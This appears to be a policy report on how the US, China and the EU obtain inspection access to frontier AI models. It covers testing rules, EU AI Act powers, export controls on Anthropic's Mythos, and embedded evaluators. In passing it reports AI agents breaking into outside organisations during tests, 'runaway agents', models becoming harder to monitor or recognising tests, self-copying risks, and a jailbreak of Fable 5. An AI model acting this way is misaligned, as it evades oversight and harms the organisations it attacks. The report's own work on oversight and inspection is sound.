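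Congress may go further. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most advanced models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a new version with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes, though Democrats will control both chambers from January. For now, developers can decline to show the federal government a model before release. The government can still use other powers against them, as it did when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but it doesn't learn how a model works by ordering a developer to withdraw it.

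### What a Chinese developer must submit

In China, a developer has to satisfy the state before releasing a model to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued the main rules since 2022, some of them jointly with other ministries. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes nearly any general-purpose chatbot. The generative AI rules do not cover companies that use a model only internally or for research.

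The developer files its algorithm with the CAC through an online system, listing the algorithm's type and field of use and attaching its own assessment of the risks. Officials learn only what the developer has written in the filing. The 2022 rules allow developers to file up to ten working days after launch, but the developer of a generative model has to finish the remaining steps before that deadline.

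The developer then registers the model itself, under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. It sends the provincial office of the CAC a file that includes a security assessment, the user agreement, the instructions for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office examines the file and passes it to Beijing. A company that builds its product on another developer's registered model goes through a lighter procedure.

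A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, sets out the tests in the security assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from undermining state power to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each group, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

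The developer may carry out the assessment itself or pay an outside firm to do it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials were also testing models with large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects. The Chinese state therefore gets both documents and black-box access before launch.

### Content and dangerous capability

These tests mostly measure what a model says to ordinary users rather than what it could do for an attacker. An assessor in China counts a refusal as a success, while CAISI's testers often have refusals removed to see what the model can do without them. Each kind of test also has a pass mark suited to its purpose. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still meet the 90 per cent rule, but a model that breaks into the imitation network once in 1,000 attempts has shown that it can do so. The 2024 document warns developers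 that models might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and weapons, but it sets no test for any of these risks.

Lee and Hedlin report that the CAC has recently gone further and now requires controls on how models behave, ways to trace them, safety tests, and protection against system vulnerabilities and loss of control. These rules address dangers closer to those American testers look for. But Lee and Hedlin also write that the authorities will eventually have to require internal safety-testing teams and pre-launch tests of the most advanced models.

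China's published rules do not require a developer to hand over its weights. Under the 2023 measures, a company that officials inspect must explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and must give them necessary technical support. An official could probably stretch that duty to cover weights, though no such case is publicly known. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which the government can then examine like anyone else.

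China's larger problem is that different institutions hold the authority and the expertise. The CAC shares oversight with the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. According to Lee and Hedlin, some agencies lack technical skill, while many of the most experienced people work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models, let alone its internal records. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, connects universities and state-backed laboratories, but it is not a testing agency and cannot make a company grant access to a model.

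Officials from the CAC and the planning commission have visited Chinese developers to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin suggest building on a framework from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and Concordia, an AI safety organisation, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow model might be available only to authorised researchers, or only through an API, while evaluators study its weights. The release of a red model would wait for a review. If the government adopted something similar, China would gain practice in giving outsiders controlled access before release.

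| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Access depth | Grey-box, with safeguards reduced or removed | Documents and black-box questions |
| What testers mainly look for | Abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking | Forbidden or harmful content |
| Timing | Before and after release; up to 30 days before release to trusted partners under the June 2026 order | Before public launch; internal use is exempt |
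| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory for public services |
| Access to closed weights | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Staff or budget | $10 million a year (Associated Press) or $15 million (Lee and Hedlin); no permanent director | No central testing body with a comparable budget |

### Whether the domestic level is a ceiling

If a government can't offer a rival more access than it has at home, the table shows that neither could offer much. Washington could offer grey-box access to models from companies that agreed, and Beijing could offer documents and a chance to ask questions. Neither could offer white-box inspection.

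The limit has exceptions. The British institute had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least two months before CAISI announced its first testing agreement with Anthropic. Going by that announcement, a foreign government got access before the American one because Anthropic was willing to give it. But Britain is an ally, and an American company would have far less reason to offer China the same access.

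A treaty can also lead a government to create the domestic powers needed to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention opens private chemical plants to international inspectors, who may come from rival states. When the Senate approved it in 1997, the United States had no law requiring companies to admit them. Congress passed one in 1998, and inspections of American industry began in 2000. Under the law, officials can seek a warrant if a plant owner refuses entry. The law also requires samples to stay in the United States and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar law for AI could require developers to admit inspectors but forbid the inspectors to take away model weights.

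So a government can promise more access than it has at home, provided that its legislature then passes the necessary laws. But in the precedent, three years passed between the Senate vote and the first industrial inspections, and AI developers would replace their models several times in that period. Until Congress acted, China would have to rely on the goodwill of American companies, so it would probably give less weight to any American offer.

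China could move faster, since its government already has broad authority over technology companies and doesn't face the same political obstacles. Its difficulty would be technical. If American inspectors ran hacking tests that no Chinese agency had run, they might understand a Chinese model better than the Chinese government did. Beijing would almost certainly want to run those tests itself first, so it needs capable testers more urgently than a new law.

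The Chinese government's legal power over companies would also make its offer of access harder to trust. It could order a developer to mislead foreign inspectors as easily as to cooperate with them, so the American side would want deeper access to guard against deception.

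## What can the European Union demand from developers outside its borders?

The European Union (EU) gives its executive, the European Commission, an explicit right to demand a developer's closed weights. The American and Chinese governments have no such explicit right. The Commission's right covers American and Chinese companies that put their models on the European market. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has never used it. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos in September 2026 after months of negotiation, and it received a version that Anthropic had already replaced.

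### The power in Article 92

The EU's right to make these demands comes from the AI Act, its main law on AI. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones, have extra duties, including testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises all developers of general-purpose models and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

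Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may examine a model to check that its developer is obeying the Act, if the documents it requested under Article 91 weren't enough. It may also examine a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and in that case it doesn't have to request documents first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

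The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording doesn't mention weights. The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Article 2 lists the kinds of access a decision may include:

| What the Commission may request | Place on the ladder | Use in the network test |
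|---|---|---|
| API access | Black-box, or grey-box if the API also returns reasoning traces or token probabilities | Run the test and score the result |
| "Internal access" | Undefined; probably grey-box or deeper | Test versions that only the developer's staff use |
| Model weights | White-box | Fine-tune the model, or search it for signs that it recognises a test |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state during an interaction | White-box if "state" includes the model's internal activity, otherwise grey-box | Pause an attack midway and change what the model has to work with |
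| Source code | The last level, with training data and infrastructure | See how the filters and agent software work |
| Hosting infrastructure | The last level | Check that customers use the same model the inspectors tested |
| Everything the developer's employees can reach | As deep as the company's own staff go | Repeat the developer's internal tests |

The list is open-ended, although the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It doesn't mention training data or model versions without safeguards. The Commission could probably still get those versions, because the developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A decision may also set minimum speeds, so a developer can't nominally comply by putting the inspectors on an overloaded server.

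The regulation doesn't specify whether the Commission may take a copy of the weights or must study them on the developer's machines. Most of the developer's risk from a leak depends on this. Each decision has to state the conditions of access, so the Commission and the developer would presumably dispute the point case by case.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the inspectors do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This hides the inspectors' questions from the developer, which addresses one half of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues described, but it doesn't give the inspectors deeper access. The developer also loses its means of checking that the inspectors stay within their mandate. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the Commission may have no good way to confirm that logging is off.

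### Experts, deadlines and fines

Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the possible fines. Evaluations have no standard length. If a developer asks for more time, the Commission considers whether a delay would damage the investigation.

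The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Applying these criteria strictly would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who learned the job by testing models under agreements with developers. The experts must also keep information confidential and maintain proper security. The developer may object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who turns out not to be independent.

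These conditions don't mention nationality. Rival states would almost certainly include it, because each would want to know whether the other's inspectors had worked for an intelligence service.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion. False, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request can bring the same fine.

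The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's documents in full, including those that other companies supplied, though the developer cannot. Their access creates another small route for leaks. The developer can also challenge the decision in the Court of Justice of the EU, a remedy that a company inspected by a rival state would lack.

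Fines take time, so the Commission also has faster measures. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings for a fine if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, or withdraw it. When journalists asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "even recall AI models".

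### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office has started by sending developers requests for information, though reports disagree about when the first ones went out. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date is probably when the public found out, because Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that day. Mätzler's date is more reliable because he is a lawyer who represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, and he describes the requests down to their title, "Simple request for information".

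It is also unclear which companies received which requests. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing answers on safety and security from more than 30 companies, including unnamed Chinese ones. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The second covered copyright and transparency and went to the 30-odd companies, which had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq is right, the AI Office may not have asked the Chinese companies anything about dangerous capabilities.

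Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, describes information requests to both companies about incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. However, its quotes from Virkkunen concern security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August letters. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that she told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that on 6 November the AI Office had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents. The simplest explanation is that general questions went out in August and questions about the incidents in November, and that the October report conflated the two. A separate October request is possible, but nothing in Virkkunen's later account suggests one.

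In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, even though developers must report serious ones. Every company had answered the August letters, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

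There is no public sign that the Commission has adopted an access decision under Article 92. Virkkunen said on 9 November that information requests always come first and that investigations were also possible. Later that month, Uuk reported that three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers had urged the EU in an open letter to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories evidently believed it had not yet done so. The Commission might have adopted a decision without announcing it, but its next step makes that look unlikely.

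The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued by its AI Office on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In these, outside evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The AI Office asks how long this access should last and what access would be appropriate, suggesting internal-only models, training data, usage logs and incident records. It also asks when a developer should be able to redact an evaluator's findings or delay their publication. The regulation already allows the Commission to demand everything an employee can reach, so the workshop is mostly about how to use that power.

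The AI Office's enforcement team had only 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission is also developing a secure testing platform with its in-house research centre, which should be ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Until the Commission has somewhere safe to keep a leading model's weights, it would be taking a considerable risk by asking for a copy, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have a good argument against handing one over.

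### Five months to reach Mythos

Anthropic presented its Mythos model in April 2026. The company considered it so good at finding security flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. The British institute was among the first testers outside the United States, but the EU was given no access.

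In early May, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the Parliament on 6 May that her talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quotes Regnier's warning that once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. The warning was the clearest attempt to use the law as leverage, and it came three months before the law could be enforced.

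OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model with similar skills. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading the company's talks with Brussels, made the offer in a letter that same month. The offer made OpenAI look cooperative while its competitor held out, and it came before the AI Office could have compelled any developer to provide access.

Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for Mythos. Anthropic told the Commission the following weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Some accounts date the offer to late May and others to June, since the news broke on 1 June. An ENISA spokesperson said at the time that "the conditions are still being agreed", The Next Web reported.

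Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that one of those conditions was for the EU to first set up a mechanism with suitable security. While the two sides were still arguing over the scope of access, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had released to approved partners in June. Anthropic then switched it off worldwide. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations got the model back.

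The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA was already testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine. That restriction seems better suited to a customer looking for flaws in its own software than to an inspector, and it might rule out a test in which the model attacks an imitation network. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA received, so it could have the model with all its safeguards on. ENISA got its access by agreement, and the AI Office, which holds the legal power, did not announce any evaluation of its own, although The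 Next Web treats the case as an early example of the AI Act working as designed.

The threat of compulsion may still have helped. Anthropic delivered within six weeks of the powers taking effect, after more than two months of talks without those powers. But the American ban had ended only a month before the powers took effect, so either change could explain the timing. OpenAI's conduct suggests that a developer may cooperate without a legal order, for the sake of its reputation and future customers.

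### What market entry can buy

The EU offers foreign developers permission to sell to European customers, but it doesn't offer the United States or China access to European models, such as those of the French company Mistral. The exchange is closer to the one between Keohane's patron and client, except that the EU offers customers instead of political deference.

Suppose the Commission demands a developer's weights. Let *L* be the leak cost to the developer, *V* the profit it expects from selling that model in Europe, and *F* the fines and restrictions it expects if it refuses and stays. If money is all that matters, it complies when

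*L* < *V* and *L* < *F*.

Raising the fine increases *F* but does not change *V*. Once the fine exceeds the value of the European market, the developer's best alternative to compliance is to leave, and raising the fine further makes no difference. The EU can therefore obtain, at most, an inspection whose leak cost is just below *V*.

For a widely sold model, *V* is large and the EU can probably demand a great deal. *V* is much smaller for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic gives to about 200 vetted organisations, many of them American. The duties also apply to each model separately, so a developer could keep selling its older models in Europe, withhold the newest one, and risk only the profit on that model. The Commission's powers under the Act are probably weakest over a model that is not offered there, because lawyers dispute how far the Act's duties apply before a model is on the market.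 Yet the models a state most wants to inspect are those that their developers consider too dangerous to sell.

Withdrawing a model also hurts Europe. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that models like Mythos help network defenders only if access stays reliable. If the Commission recalled a model, European companies and public bodies would lose it while attackers elsewhere might keep using it. A developer may therefore doubt that the Commission would go through with a recall.

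Competition between developers gives the EU leverage, because a company that leaves Europe loses its customers there to the companies that stay. OpenAI's letter in May shows how quickly a competitor can step in. The Commission has more leverage when several developers have comparable models and at least one is willing to cooperate.

That advantage disappears if the developers' home government gives them all the same instruction. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that in September the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior official called this standing policy for every new frontier model. Although Britain is a close ally, its institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either, and the institute's director wrote that no organisation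 outside the United States had it. The EU's legal power could hardly have secured access when no other foreign government had managed to get it.

In the inequality, an order from Washington adds a penalty *H* for complying, so the developer now weighs *L* + *H* against *V* and *F*. For an American company, *H* might include prosecution, lost government contracts and restrictions on its business at home. *H* would usually be far larger than the company's European earnings from one model. The Commission could still fine the company, but that would punish it for obeying its own government and soon turn the dispute into one between Brussels and Washington. The United States already treats European technology rules as a trade issue, according to The Next Web, and the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European competitiveness.

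If the European Union offers a developer market entry in exchange for access to its model, the developer benefits, but its home state bears part of the harm from any leak. That state may lose a military or intelligence advantage if foreign inspectors learn how the model works. A deal that is profitable for Anthropic can therefore be bad for the United States, and the US government has no reason to allow it unless it gets something too.

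Beijing can't threaten to shut OpenAI and Anthropic out of its market, as the European Union can, because neither company offers its models in mainland China. Beijing could offer to let them in, but Washington would be unlikely to accept new customers for American companies in exchange for opening their models.

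## Can private developers block an agreement between governments?

An American developer could probably block an agreement for now, because no federal law clearly requires it to let a foreign inspector examine its models. A Chinese developer would find it much harder to refuse Beijing. The US government can also be an obstacle. In June 2026, it cut off foreign access that Anthropic wanted to give.

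### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with its counterpart abroad and with the groups at home whose support it needs. He called the set of agreements that could win that support the government's win-set. Two governments can reach a workable deal only if their win-sets overlap. Putnam counted informal support as well as votes in a legislature, including the support of those who have to carry the agreement out. A developer that holds a model's weights is one of them.

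George Tsebelis, another political scientist, called an actor a veto player if the status quo can't change without its agreement. He argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that an extra veto player can shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but never enlarge it. Let *G*₁ and *G*₂ be the deals that the two governments would accept if they had only themselves to please, and *D*₁ to *D*ₙ the deals that each developer would accept. The possible agreements are then

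*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ *D*₁ ∩ … ∩ *D*ₙ.

Suppose Beijing wants at least 20 days of testing with safeguards off, Washington would allow up to 30, and an American developer would allow up to 10. The governments could agree on anything from 20 to 30 days on their own, but the developer's limit rules out a deal. If Washington would allow only five days, the deal would fail whatever the developer's limit.

The formula assumes that the agreement covers every developer's models. If the inspecting state would accept access to any one leading model, a single willing developer is enough, and the others can't block the agreement. But such access is unlikely to satisfy a state worried about dangerous capabilities, since the model it most wants to inspect may belong to a company that refuses.

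A developer that has no right to refuse access can still obstruct it to some extent. Its engineers know which software gets the best performance from the model and how to keep it running. They could give inspectors a poorly configured agent, and a government without equally skilled staff might not notice.

### The request in Singapore

In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report.

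The request was made unofficially, at a Track 2 dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial meetings that often prepare the way for formal talks. But US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the news alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. An unofficial request can still have a government's approval, and it lets the government find out whether a company might agree without risking a formal refusal.

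The refusal seems to have been Anthropic's own decision. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order issued two months later as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Still, the episode is weak evidence that a company could block a treaty, because the US government had not asked Anthropic to agree and evidently welcomed its refusal.

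Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of whether the company can resist its own government. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on contracts that allowed "any lawful purpose". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. But by mid-April the White House was negotiating with the company to use Mythos in the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, but it kept some bargaining power because officials wanted its model.

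### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order applied worldwide and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Both models were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier, was heavily safeguarded, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted.

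The order also covered "deemed exports", which happen when a foreigner receives controlled technology inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Allies got no exemption, so a British inspector would have needed a licence, as would a Chinese one.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that this was the only way to be sure of complying. The company would otherwise have had to establish the nationality of a very large number of users. Greenberg Traurig points out that the problem extends beyond people who log in directly, because many businesses build the models into their own software through the API, where a foreign employee might use them unknowingly.

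The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, in which a user asks the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company called the technique narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

Anthropic had recently added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Days before the export order, the White House had SK Telecom's access revoked over alleged ties to China, according to a Wired report cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Amazon then told the White House about weaknesses it had found in Fable 5's safeguards, which appears to have added to officials' concerns, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

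The China link remains an allegation. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that South Korea's three major operators had all denied involvement before Wired named SK Telecom. It also cites a Washington Post account that Anthropic had added organisations to its access list without promptly telling the authorities. If that account is right, the government objected partly to the company's freedom to choose its own foreign users.

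Washington relaxed the order in two stages. A letter in late June allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks these commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

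In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress questioned the legal basis. They understood that Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. On his reading, a single department can quickly stop a developer from giving any foreigner access to its models.

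An inspection agreement needs the consent of both the American government and the developer, because either can block a foreign government's access to the developer's models. In 2026 the American government was usually the stricter of the two, so the developers' veto would start to matter only once the government wanted a deal.

### Could Washington compel a developer?

Export controls would do little directly to make a developer cooperate, because they can only prohibit. The Commerce Department could license Chinese inspectors to use Mythos, but a licence doesn't oblige Anthropic to let them in. The department could threaten new controls as leverage, much as it extracted promises from Anthropic in June. If it carried out the threat, a court might well ask how it protected national security to restrict access to a model because its owner had refused to show it to a rival.

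The Defense Production Act of 1950 is broader. It lets the president require companies to put government defence contracts ahead of other work, and lets the government demand information and inspect records and property for the Act's purposes. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report their safety test results, but Trump later revoked the order. A president could probably use the Act to let American officials examine a model more closely. Admitting a rival's inspectors is harder to justify as national defence, although a president might argue that verified limits on Chinese AI protect the country. The Act also restricts the disclosure of confidential information that the government obtains under it, unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

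A developer could also object that an inspection takes its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the government test data on its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it confidential, but not if the company had submitted it knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress might therefore strengthen its position by making foreign inspection a condition of selling the most advanced models.

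A successful takings claim would normally get the company money rather than stop the inspection. The award could be enormous, because a judge would have to estimate how much of the company's value a leak had destroyed, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round before the June order. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so officials who brought in foreign inspectors would want a statute that clearly authorized the disclosure.

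No American court is known to have decided how any of this applies to a foreign inspection of an AI model. A government that wanted to honor its agreement would do better to ask Congress for a specific law, as it did for chemical plants. It might also get considerable cooperation through informal pressure. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited its rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without an order like the one Anthropic received. But companies have so far cooperated in this way to keep foreigners out, and they would lose far more by opening a model to China.

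### How far a Chinese company could refuse

Chinese law gives companies much less ground to resist. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Openly defying the authorities is also dangerous for a business. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticised them.

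Beijing can forbid access too. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A Chinese developer that wanted to admit American inspectors to win foreign customers would almost certainly have to ask Beijing for permission first.

Chinese companies could still resist quietly to some extent. Officials with little technical skill might not notice if a developer supplied an older version of its model or held back its best agent software. A company can also lobby while governments negotiate, particularly if officials regard it as a national champion.

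The difference between the two systems could give American negotiators an advantage. Putnam observed that a small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that would be approved at home, can strengthen a negotiator because the other side has to make an offer that the domestic veto players will accept. American officials could tell Beijing that their companies would never agree to white-box inspection, and Beijing might believe them. Chinese officials couldn't make the same claim convincingly.

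But the excuse is less convincing after a deal. Putnam distinguished a government that deliberately breaks an agreement from one that fails to get it carried out at home. If Anthropic turned Chinese inspectors away, Beijing would struggle to tell which had happened. It would be suspicious because the June order got Mythos switched off worldwide in one evening, and Washington would have trouble explaining why it couldn't also get Anthropic to admit inspectors.

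### What companies would want in return

With *L* again the leak cost, *C* the value of whatever the government offers and *R* what the developer would lose by refusing, a developer that cares only about money consents when

*L* ≤ *C* + *R*.

A new law would raise *R*. Without one, Washington has to raise *C* or find a form of inspection with a lower *L*.

A developer would probably ask first for protection from liability in case inspectors stole customers' data or used a model without safeguards to attack somebody. One precedent is the Defense Production Act, which shields companies from damages that result from obeying an order under it. Another is the American law on chemical inspections, which lets companies claim compensation from the United States for harm that international inspectors cause. A general immunity would be awkward for Anthropic to request, because its chief executive,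 Dario Amodei, has written that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But he also wants courts to apportion responsibility by fault, which would fit a narrower rule that makes the government pay for harm done by inspectors it invites.

For security, developers would want a say in who the inspectors are, which machines they use and what they may take away with them. They would also want some subjects excluded. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

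Equal treatment matters because an inspection that weakens one American company helps its American competitors as well as China. Anthropic complained in June that the government had restricted its models over abilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had, and the members of Congress asked whether Commerce had judged all developers by the same standard. A developer would have a similar complaint if Chinese inspectors examined only its model. Including every developer would remove that complaint, but it would give more companies a veto if each could refuse. A law that bound them all would solve both problems. Anthropic (2026) already asks for general legal duties in its *Advanced AI Framework*, including a duty on frontier developers to engage external evaluators, but that duty does not extend to inspections by foreign governments.

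### The embedded evaluators

The companies' pledges to admit outsiders give some idea of how much access they will tolerate. On 12 September, Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

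This would have been a large change from June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI in keeping the September promise, announcing on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November.

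| | METR at OpenAI, June | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning traces, through an API | Office space, company hardware and internal systems for six people; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, for a team of six |
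| Length | One evaluation | Pledged as permanent | Four months |
| Publication | OpenAI's approval needed | No veto on findings; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; claims based on staff conversations need its formal attestation or independent proof |

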